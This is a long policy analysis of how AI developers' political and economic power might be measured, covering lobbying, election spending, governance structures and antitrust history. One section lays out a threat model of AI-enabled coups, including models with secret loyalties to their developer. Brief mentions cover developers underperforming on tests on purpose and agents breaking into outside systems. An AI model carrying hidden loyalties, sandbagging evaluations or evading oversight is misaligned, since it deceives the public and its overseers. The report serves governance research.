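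Much of the lobbying also goes through other organisations. For this reason, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts 11 technology companies together with their trade associations, and puts their first-quarter lobbying spending at $20 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group with its own lobbyists. A developer facing a limit on lobbying could get around it by paying higher membership fees to such a group.

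In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted lobbyists rather than spending. They searched five years of lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists worked on these issues, 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hiring. Tanglis and O'Grady, who work for the advocacy group Public Citizen, conclude that this surge has effectively throttled federal regulation.

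Their count does not establish that. It includes lobbyists who mentioned AI only once among many subjects, and many of the lobbyists' clients are not on the developers' side. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, whose members stand to lose if AI can write songs, spent more on registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. A bill's failure is also weak evidence of lobbying, because only about 1 or 2 percent of all bills become law. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, so one would expect one or two to pass even without lobbying against them.

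### Money in the midterm elections

McCarty and Shahshahani could study lobbying alone because in their data companies spent far more on it than on campaigns. In 2026 the AI industry spent more on campaigns than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center calculates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the November elections. The four companies in the table spent about $25 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, including some by Meta and Google on matters unrelated to AI.

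Most of the election money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group in that network. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not be spent on elections.

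The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for both sides, from federal records, is slightly lower at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

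Bores lost even though Public First, which backed him, had spent nearly twice as much as its opponents, so spending alone does not explain the result. Leading the Future could claim the result as a victory and a warning to other legislators. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not replace an opponent of the industry with an ally. Nobody knows whether Bores would have won if both networks had stayed out.

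Leading the Future then became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and by late October only 5 percent of the direct spending Sledge analysed had gone to contested general-election races. The super PACs' success rate is therefore a poor measure of their influence, because a group that backs candidates who are certain to win will have a high success rate without changing any results. Its support may still earn it some gratitude from the winners.

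The two networks did badly when they backed candidates in close races. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

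The effect of AI money on the elections is hard to isolate, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and Republican candidates were struggling with or without it. Still, the industry spent $79 million on 68 seats and did not get the Congress it wanted. There was also spending on both sides of the regulation debate. In the most expensive race of the year, most of the money was on the side of regulation, although POGO quotes an advocate of AI regulation who says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

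### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

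Anthropic lobbied hard throughout the dispute. Axios found that its first-quarter reports listed military procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the main points of contention. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models were unavailable while it hurried to negotiate. OpenAI also faced government delays to its latest model and set its own record for lobbying in the same quarter.

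A company with more than a trillion dollars of expected profits therefore could not get two departments of its own government to change their positions. But in August a judge in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government's ability to refuse a developer may depend on how much it relies on that developer's systems, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

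The timing also counts against lobbying as an early warning. Companies lobby most when a government threatens them. Anthropic's spending rose by 344 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when its relations with the administration were at their worst, so an overseer who took the increase as a sign of growing influence would have had it backwards. Nvidia better fits the view that lobbying spending reflects influence. In 2025 it spent seven times as much on lobbying as in 2024, and the government reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. But Nvidia had other means of persuasion, including a chief executive with access to the president, so nobody can tell how much the lobbyists contributed.

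### What would measure influence?

Researchers can get closer to what Dahl meant by power than spending totals do, though each method misses something.

Software can compare the text of laws with drafts that companies wrote. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used this approach on state bills and found at least 10,000 copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, more than 2,100 of which became law. Doing the same for AI would require developers to hand over the drafts they give to legislators. A match would show where the words came from but not whether the legislator would have written a similar rule anyway. The method also can't detect when a company has kept a bill off the agenda, because there is no text to compare.

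Hiring leaves better records, since American lobbyists must disclose the senior government posts they held in the previous 20 years. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a senator and found that their revenue fell by 24 percent on average when that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients had apparently been paying for access.

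People also move from industry into government, and lobbying reports do not cover these moves. In October 2026 the White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to assess the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists its vice chairs, who include Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Kupor is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that month. A count of such appointments would suggest whose views get a hearing, but an overseer could not use it to predict how Kupor or Ferguson will decide.

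Exemptions are the clearest outcome of lobbying because the public record shows the benefit when a legislature frees named companies from a law that binds everyone else.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

In September 2026 a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could threaten human existence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models, and on September 29 leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump, who had called such warnings a hoax earlier in the month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the companies' promises remained voluntary.

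The companies also wanted an exemption from antitrust law. The safety argument for one is that a developer that slows down alone may hand its lead to a less careful rival, so the leading companies would have to slow down together. They had reason to consider slowing down, since AI companies had just disclosed new cases of their agents breaking into outside systems during tests, including government websites. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and an agreement to delay better products looks very much like that.

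Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they accept that safety talks should go ahead under a suitable structure. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown would entrench the leading developers just as others were trying to catch up. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, on regulation in general: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

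Whether the critics are right depends mainly on who has to slow down. If only the leaders pause, other developers catch up, perhaps as quickly as they did with GPT-4. That would reduce the leaders' market power, so a cynical explanation is harder to believe. If the agreement binds everyone, or sets conditions that only a very large company can meet, the current ranking stays fixed and the leaders keep their customers without training anything better. A sincere safety advocate might also want the second version, because a pause that lets a careless developer catch up achieves little. The terms of the agreement therefore matter more than the motives of Amodei and Altman.

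There are already legal tools narrower than a general antitrust exemption. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision, with an antitrust defence for actions taken under the agreement. If developers turned down a similar arrangement and insisted on meeting without officials, the critics' case would become much stronger.

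### Could influence trigger oversight?

A law that imposed duties on companies because they lobbied would conflict with the American Constitution, which protects the right to petition the government. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to antitrust in 1961, in a case about the conflict between railways and trucks that Stigler later studied. Railways had paid for a publicity campaign against the truckers that helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier loads. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to attempts to influence legislation, even when the aim was to hurt a competitor.

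Governments can more easily justify requiring disclosure. They could require developers to report in one place their lobbying, their payments to trade associations and political groups, the drafts they give to officials, and the former officials they employ. As with other reporting duties, a false alarm would do little harm. The information would be most useful to an investigator who already had another reason to look at the company.

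Companies can hide lobbying inside a trade association, but they have to ask for an exemption openly, and a legislature can attach conditions before it agrees, such as an expiry date, officials at every meeting, published minutes, and confidential reports on prices and compute from every participating company. A developer that wanted the exemption for safety would lose little by accepting these conditions.

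## The case for measuring control of the most capable AI

A legislature can attach conditions to an antitrust exemption because developers have to ask for one, but a company whose AI was far better than everyone else's might not need to ask for anything. It could charge ordinary prices, have modest sales and spend little on lobbying, and still be able to act against the wishes of its customers, investors and government. People who fear this case most think an overseer should track how far ahead a developer's best AI is and how few people can direct it.

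### From better AI to seized power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, made the best-known argument for this view in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup's outcome depends mostly on what officers expect other officers to do, because few want to fight on the losing side. Plotters have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions, but only because the rest of the army stood aside.

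Large projects have always needed many people who found them at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. AI could change this by doing the work of people who might refuse. Hadshar develops this point in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

This step depends heavily on forecasts. The AI would have to do nearly everything, since a regime that still relied on 10,000 human technicians could face a strike. It would also have to be obedient, because plotters who feared that their AI might turn on them would be less willing to try.

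Whom the AI obeys also matters. A government might train military systems to follow the head of state instead of the law. A few people might have sole access to the best AI for hacking and planning. Or a developer might build in a secret loyalty, so that the model behaves normally while working for someone its users don't know about. Because AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty could spread to later models, including ones that armies use. Auditors would find a secret loyalty hardest to detect when the developer's AI was much better than their own.

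None of this works unless one group gets well ahead. Davidson and colleagues expect that to happen when AI can do AI research, because the first developer to reach that point could use its models to build better ones and increase its lead. Developers are trying to get there. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, which warns investors that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

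Finally, everyone else has to fail to stop the group in time. That is more likely if the developer works in secret, if AI improves faster than legislatures can respond, or if officials get their advice from the AI they are meant to oversee.

Hadshar's later work adds ways that power could become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a country where elections continue and voters choose whoever promises the most generous handouts, while a handful of very rich people settle foreign policy and investment. A company might also outgrow everyone else. If it earned 1 percent of the world's output, which no company does now, and doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would have half the total in about seven years. Revenue figures would show this growth well in advance, so the complaint that commercial measures miss the danger applies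 mainly to seizures of power and to secrecy.

### What an overseer could measure

The argument suggests six measures.

| Measure | How an overseer could observe it |
|---|---|
| Lead over the second-best developer | Run the same tests on each developer's best model and count the months since the leader first reached the runner-up's present score |
| Gap between internal and released models | Test the best model that staff use against the best that customers can buy |
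| Compute spent on internal research | Confidential reports, checked against cloud companies' records |
| Automation of AI research | Give AI a fixed set of real research tasks, and time staff with and without it |
| Number of people who can direct the systems | Voting rights, rules on releases, and logs of who can change a model's training |
| Governments' dependence on one supplier | Share of agencies' AI work that runs on one developer's models, and the time needed to switch |

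Leads are better measured in months than in test points, because test scores show no gap between two models that both score 100 percent. By either measure, leads among released models have been short, as GPT-4's was, and the top places still change quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled with the practical quality of its models compared with OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, and customers disliked several of its releases.

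But a lead in months can stay the same while the gap in progress grows. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another and both improve at the same speed, until the leader's AI becomes good enough at research to triple the leader's speed. The follower needs three months to reach the same point and triple its own speed. In those three months the leader makes nine months' worth of progress at the original speed and the follower makes three. The gap widens from three months' worth of progress to nine, though the follower is still three months behind by the calendar. An overseer therefore has to track the speed of progress as well as the lead.

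Rankings of released models can also leave out the models that matter most. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the public did not know how good the best model was. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release anything that good at mathematics for months. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they have not released. This measure would need a broad definition of "in use", because otherwise a developer could keep its best model out of the measure indefinitely by calling it unfinished.

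The share of compute spent on research is a poor measure on its own, and the amount is a better one. According to Epoch AI, research's share of OpenAI's compute fell to about half in 2025 from a higher level in 2024. But OpenAI's total compute grew so quickly that half of it at the end of 2025 was more than twice the total a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents, a little more than that half, could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

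Automation is awkward to measure because its effects come late. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of research work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a)

If automated work took almost no time, automating half of AI research would double its speed, automating 90 percent would make it about ten times faster, and automating 99 percent about a hundred times faster. The real gains would be smaller, because experiments take time on scarce chips however clever the researcher is. Even so, a developer could report steady progress from 50 to 90 percent without outsiders realising that this speeds up research far more than the first 50 percent did.

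Staff are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools are far better now, but the trial is a good reason to time the work instead of surveying staff.

The American government has so far kept several AI suppliers. The Pentagon had signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could fall out with Anthropic and still have alternatives. The number of contracts is only a rough measure of dependence, because an agency with four contracts may have built all its important software around one model. The agency could check by switching off one supplier for a week and counting the systems that stop working.

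### Who can give the orders

Votes are the easiest part of control to observe, because the law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share with 50.1 percent of the general votes belongs to the Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the general votes.

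Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board then divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for an outsider to replace the directors quickly.

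But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, so the founders' votes don't choose most of the board. Four of the trust's five seats belong to the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The fifth is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

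The trust's influence over the AI is indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their main power is to choose directors. The founders helped select the first trustees. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only while the employees support it.

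Outsiders still can't tell who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that required executives to defer to the board. The trust's rules were not public either when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company's arrangements shortly before the filing.

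OpenAI has clearer rules about releases. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on the advice of an internal group. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, but the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

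The other three developers belong to companies that one or two people control. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes at over 60 percent, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin's share of Alphabet's at 90 percent. But 90 percent is close to their share of one special class of stock, and Alphabet's annual reports put their share of all votes at a little over half.

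Elon Musk held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before it listed, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Critics expected him to have 79 percent of the votes and 42 percent of the equity after the listing, according to a letter described in Fortune (2026). The exact figure hardly matters, because his Class B shares elect a majority of the board (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1*, 2026, cover). Only a vote of those shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters in April, so he can't be removed without his own votes.

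| Developer (parent) | Dominant holder | Who chooses most directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% of general votes | A trust with five seats |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the equity | OpenAI Foundation |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with over 60% of votes | Zuckerberg |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over half of votes | Page and Brin |
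| SpaceXAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of votes before listing | Musk |

Formal control can also fail in practice. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its right to dismiss Altman. Four days later he was back, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety. The staff decided the outcome because the company could not function without them. They used that power to bring a chief executive back, and another time they might use it to restrain one. A company that had automated most of its research could ignore its staff in either case.

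Voting control is a weak warning sign on its own because it is very common and hardly changes. By Lichtenberg's figures, 41 percent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, usually to keep votes with the founders. Zuckerberg controlled Meta long before anyone worried about its AI. A trigger based on votes alone would catch hundreds of harmless companies and would not respond as the danger grew. Voting control is more informative when combined with a measure of how capable the company's AI is, because a nine-month lead is more worrying when one person can decide what to do with it.

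Most criticism of these structures comes from people who want to protect shareholders, and their remedies may not protect the public. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) argues that SpaceX's charter and its incorporation in Texas would let Musk divide the gains in his own favour. Giving each share one vote would help with that, but it would hand control to large investment funds, which might well press a developer to release a risky model sooner. Anthropic's founders defend their votes as protection against that pressure.

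### Short leads and strong states

Critics can point out that every lead so far has been short. If AI research proves hard to automate, or experiments depend mainly on chips, the first developer to use AI researchers might gain a few months and then slow down. Hadshar accepts that power might stay spread out by default for reasons like these. The reply is that past leads come from a time when people did the research and rivals could study each new model as soon as it went on sale. Rivals would lose that opportunity if a leader stopped selling its best model.

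The short leads are also a poor reason not to measure them, because an indicator that shows no danger in a year with little danger is working properly.

A stronger criticism is that governments have armies, police and courts, while a company has only offices and rented computers. The export controls on Anthropic showed that the American government can hurt a leading developer. A state can also cut off a data centre's electricity, and a company with a lead of a few months probably could not resist that.

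Two of the routes in *AI-Enabled Coups* don't require a company to defeat the state. In one, an official uses AI against the rest of the government. In the other, the army already depends on systems that someone else secretly controls. Both routes capture the state's own force, so whoever succeeds gains more power if the state is strong. This is why it matters to measure how far governments depend on one supplier, and why a regulator should apply the same measures to a government's own AI projects as to companies.

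### Secrecy and the missing precedent

Nearly all of these measures depend on what companies choose to disclose. "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed", Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker, because companies have to publish so little. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially in June. A developer could also move research compute into a product budget, or deliberately do badly on a test that might trigger new duties.

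Regulators could reduce the problem by putting testers inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic intends to accept these testers whatever its rivals do, although it will slow its research only as part of an industry-wide agreement. Testers who can run a company's best internal model don't have to trust the company's account of it, as long as they know the model exists. A law would therefore have to protect employees who report a hidden model and punish the executives who hid it.

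The hardest problem is setting a threshold for how large a lead is dangerous. No company has ever used AI to take over a country, and 80,000 Hours observes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so there is no record to show whether a six-month lead is harmless or an emergency. Estimates of the risk also depend heavily on guesswork. The argument has about five steps: AI can replace the people who might refuse, it obeys a few people, one group gets far ahead, that group wants to seize power, and nobody stops it. If each step has a 60 percent chance, given the previous ones, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. At 30 percent each, it is about 0.2 percent.

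If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1 percent probability, and the two guesses lead to opposite decisions. If the duty is only to let evaluators in, a false alarm does much less harm, and a miss might be 9,999 times as bad. The threshold then falls to 0.01 percent, and both guesses favour acting. This gives even people who find the story unlikely a reason to support testing and reporting. It doesn't support breaking up a developer once its lead passes some number of months.

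Some of the steps can be tested well before the last one. A regulator with two or three years of reports could check whether developers that automate more of their research pull ahead of those that automate less. If they don't, one group getting far ahead becomes much less likely.

This calculation also omits a harm that a false alarm can do. Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official. An agency that knew the state of every developer's best model would itself be worth capturing. Sending the reports to the legislature and independent auditors as well as the executive would lower that risk, but more people could then leak them.

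## Whether the measures gave warning in past monopoly cases

People who favour different measures disagree first about timing. Those who watch compute expect it to move years before prices do, while those who prefer profit accept a later signal because it is harder to explain away. Six American antitrust cases allow a rough test, because in each a court or the government has reached a decision that can be compared with the company's earlier figures.

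### Standard Oil, 1870 to 1911

John D. Rockefeller and his partners set up the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 with $1 million of capital and two refineries. By April 1879, according to the U.S. Circuit Court's *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1909), they had acquired more than 40 competing refineries. By about 1880 they controlled some 90 percent of the country's refining.

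The earliest sign of Standard Oil's power was in its freight contracts. Anyone could build a refinery in the 1870s, but refiners depended on the railways. Citizendium's *Standard Oil Company* explains that Standard ended the railways' price wars by guaranteeing each of them an agreed share of the freight, so no railway could gain traffic by cutting its rates. Officials noticed, and Ida Tarbell's *The History of the Standard Oil Company* recounts that the company came before congressional committees in 1872 and 1876, amid suspicions that it was receiving rebates from the railways.

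Profits were harder to interpret. Tarbell's chapter on prices, reproduced by PageTutor, reports that Standard Oil paid a dividend of $3.15 million in 1879 on capital of $3.5 million, or 90 percent. But that capital figure left out most of the company's holdings, which came to $72 million by 1883. Net earnings were over $8 million in 1885 and over $15 million in 1886. In 1889 they were about 15 percent of net holdings, a good return but hardly proof of monopoly.

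The gap between the prices of crude and refined oil is better evidence. For ten years it never fell below its 1879 level, although pipelines and new by-products had cut Standard's costs. It narrowed in 1889, when independent refiners and Russian exporters threatened to take customers in Europe. The Cato Institute points out that Tarbell was not a neutral observer, since her brother was treasurer of a rival oil company and checked her articles. Market value gave no warning because Rockefeller refused to list the company on the New York Stock Exchange.

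Political spending came to light last. American Heritage's *Hearst's Little Time Bomb* describes how John Archbold, who ran Standard Oil day to day, asked Senator Joseph Foraker in February 1900 to see to an "objectionable bill" and sent him $30,000 that spring. The public learned of this in September 1908, when the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst read the letters aloud at a campaign rally. Foraker answered that the money was for legal work. When Theodore Roosevelt heard in 1904 that Standard Oil had given his campaign $100,000, he insisted that his staff return the money if the report was true (*Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to George B. Cortelyou*, 1904). His government sued the company in 1906.

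Legal action against Standard Oil was slow even after it began. Ohio's supreme court ruled against the Standard Oil trust in 1892, but Rockefeller's group kept majority stakes in the successor companies and in 1899 put them under one holding company in New Jersey. The federal government sued in November 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup in May 1911, about 30 years after Standard's share of refining peaked. By then new competitors had pushed that share below 70 percent, which is one reason the Cato Institute thinks the court decided wrongly.

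The breakup then made the owners richer. Rockefeller's fortune rose from about $300 million in May 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913, and economists still disagree about why. Using wealth as a measure of power would have made Standard Oil look more dangerous after the breakup than before it.

### Five later cases

The table gives a date when each measure already looked high. Profits and market values come from company accounts and share prices. Market shares come from court findings or government allegations. Lobbying figures come from federal reports, which are comparable only from the late 1990s, after Congress tightened the disclosure law in 1995.

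| Company | Market share | Profit | Market value | Politics | What the law did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | About 80% of US telephones by the 1930s | $6.9 billion in 1981, within limits that regulators set | About $48 billion in 1981, at or near the top for decades | A 1976 bill to protect it drew nearly 200 sponsors in Congress | Suits in 1949 and 1974, settlements in 1956 and 1982 |
| IBM | About 70% of large computers in the 1960s | 13% of revenue in 1968 | About $36 billion in 1968, the highest in the US | No comparable record | Suit in 1969, dropped in 1982 |
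| Microsoft | Over 90% of PC operating systems by about 1990 | 25% of revenue in 1991 | Passed IBM's in January 1993, at about $27 billion | $3.7 million of lobbying in 1998 | Suit in 1998, settlement in 2001 |
| Google | 80% of searches in 2009 | 35% operating margin in 2009 | Over $200 billion in late 2007 | $18 million of lobbying in 2012 | Suit in 2020, liability in 2024, remedies in 2025 |
| Meta | At least 65% from 2012, by the government's disputed count | 50% operating margin in 2017 | About $104 billion at its 2012 listing | Nearly $20 million of lobbying in 2020 | Suit in 2020, Meta won in 2025 |

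In past monopoly cases, market share looked high before profit did, or at about the same time. Market value reflected Microsoft's rise before sales did. When investors first valued Microsoft above IBM, IBM's sales were still about 20 times as large. But Microsoft already had more than 90 percent of its market by then, so an overseer would have learned little from its market value.

AT&T's profits gave no warning of its monopoly power. Regulators set telephone prices to allow a fixed return on the company's investment, so its profits looked ordinary no matter how few alternatives its customers had. The second antitrust suit arose from the company's treatment of rivals such as MCI, which needed connections to AT&T's network. Profit could also fail to reveal the power of an AI developer whose prices a government controls.

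In the Microsoft trial, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that an internal Microsoft study from 1997 had considered charging $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 and picked $89 because it would bring in the most revenue. Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, argued from the same theory as the Lerner index that a true monopolist would have charged many times more than Microsoft did. His argument did not persuade the appeals court, which relied mainly on Microsoft's market share and on how hard it was for a rival operating system to attract software.

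Changes in lobbying spending came at the wrong times to give warning. Microsoft's spending rose from $3.7 million in 1998 to more than $6 million in 2000, after the government had sued. Google's reached almost $22 million in 2018 but fell below $9 million in 2020, the year the government sued it, although its share of searches had grown to nearly 90 percent by then.

The longest delays came after the measures had given warning. Microsoft had held over 90 percent of its market for about eight years when the Justice Department sued, and the suit against Google came 11 years after its share reached 80 percent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun investigating Microsoft in 1990, and in January 2013 it closed an inquiry into Google although some of its staff had recommended a suit. Officials had the numbers but disagreed about how to interpret them, so an earlier indicator would have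 started that disagreement sooner without resolving it.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives one reason the warnings came late. Antitrust suits mostly depend on evidence about the current market, whereas a forecast has to come from the market's structure, such as its economies of scale. By the time the evidence is good enough for a court, the market may have moved on. Petrol had overtaken kerosene the year before Standard Oil was broken up. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

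### Alarms that faded

IBM reached worrying levels on every measure for which there are figures. The Justice Department sued the company in January 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later as "without merit", on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. By then, smaller and cheaper computers were already taking business from IBM, which lost $8.1 billion in 1993.

This may not have been a false alarm. IBM began to sell software separately from its machines in 1969, months after the suit, which made room for an independent software industry. If the suit pushed IBM into that decision, the alarm did some good and helped to cause the decline that later made it look unnecessary. IBM's economists also disputed the market share behind the alarm, and calculated a much smaller one by counting many more kinds of equipment and suppliers as competition.

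Other dominant companies lost their position without much legal intervention. General Motors sold about half of all American cars in the early 1960s and went bankrupt in 2009. Goldstein and Salib cite MySpace, a social network that collapsed quickly once Facebook appeared. Neither example shows that a high market share is harmless while it lasts.

The FTC's case against Meta depended on whether a past warning of monopoly power still held. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove current monopoly power, regardless of whether Meta had it in the past. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, which made Meta's share too low to support the case. The ruling leaves open whether Meta never had a monopoly or had one until TikTok arrived.

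### Companies bought before they had revenue

In April 2012, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion. Instagram had 13 employees, about 30 million users and no revenue. Every financial measure in the previous sections would have been zero for Instagram, and the purchase would not have changed any of them for Facebook.

The price Facebook paid for Instagram did stand out, at about $77 million per employee for a business with no sales. Because American merger review depends on the size of a deal, the FTC had to review the purchase, and it let the deal through in August 2012. In an email that year, Mark Zuckerberg had agreed that one aim was to neutralise a potential competitor, but no indicator in the accounts could have revealed that motive. Nobody knows whether Instagram would have become a serious rival on its own, so even this best-known miss is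 only a probable one.

Merger rules based on revenue can miss important deals in AI too. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion, roughly 86 times its annual revenue of about $150 million. The European Union normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in Europe, and Hugging Face falls well short. A measure based on the deal's price would have flagged it. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would tie developers to Nvidia's chips.

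### The order for AI developers

The Standard Oil case suggests that control of a scarce input comes first, then market share, then profit, and that political payments become visible only at the end. For an AI developer, the matching order would be compute contracts, capability, revenue, profit and lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best test of this order because they have no older business that would make each step harder to date.

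| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First large compute deal | 2019, Microsoft | 2023, Google and Amazon |
| Model at or near the top | GPT-4, trained by August 2022 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 |
| Annualised revenue above $1 billion | 2023 | About January 2025 |
| First quarterly operating profit | None published | Second quarter of 2026, then a loss |
| First year of federal lobbying | 2023 | 2023 |

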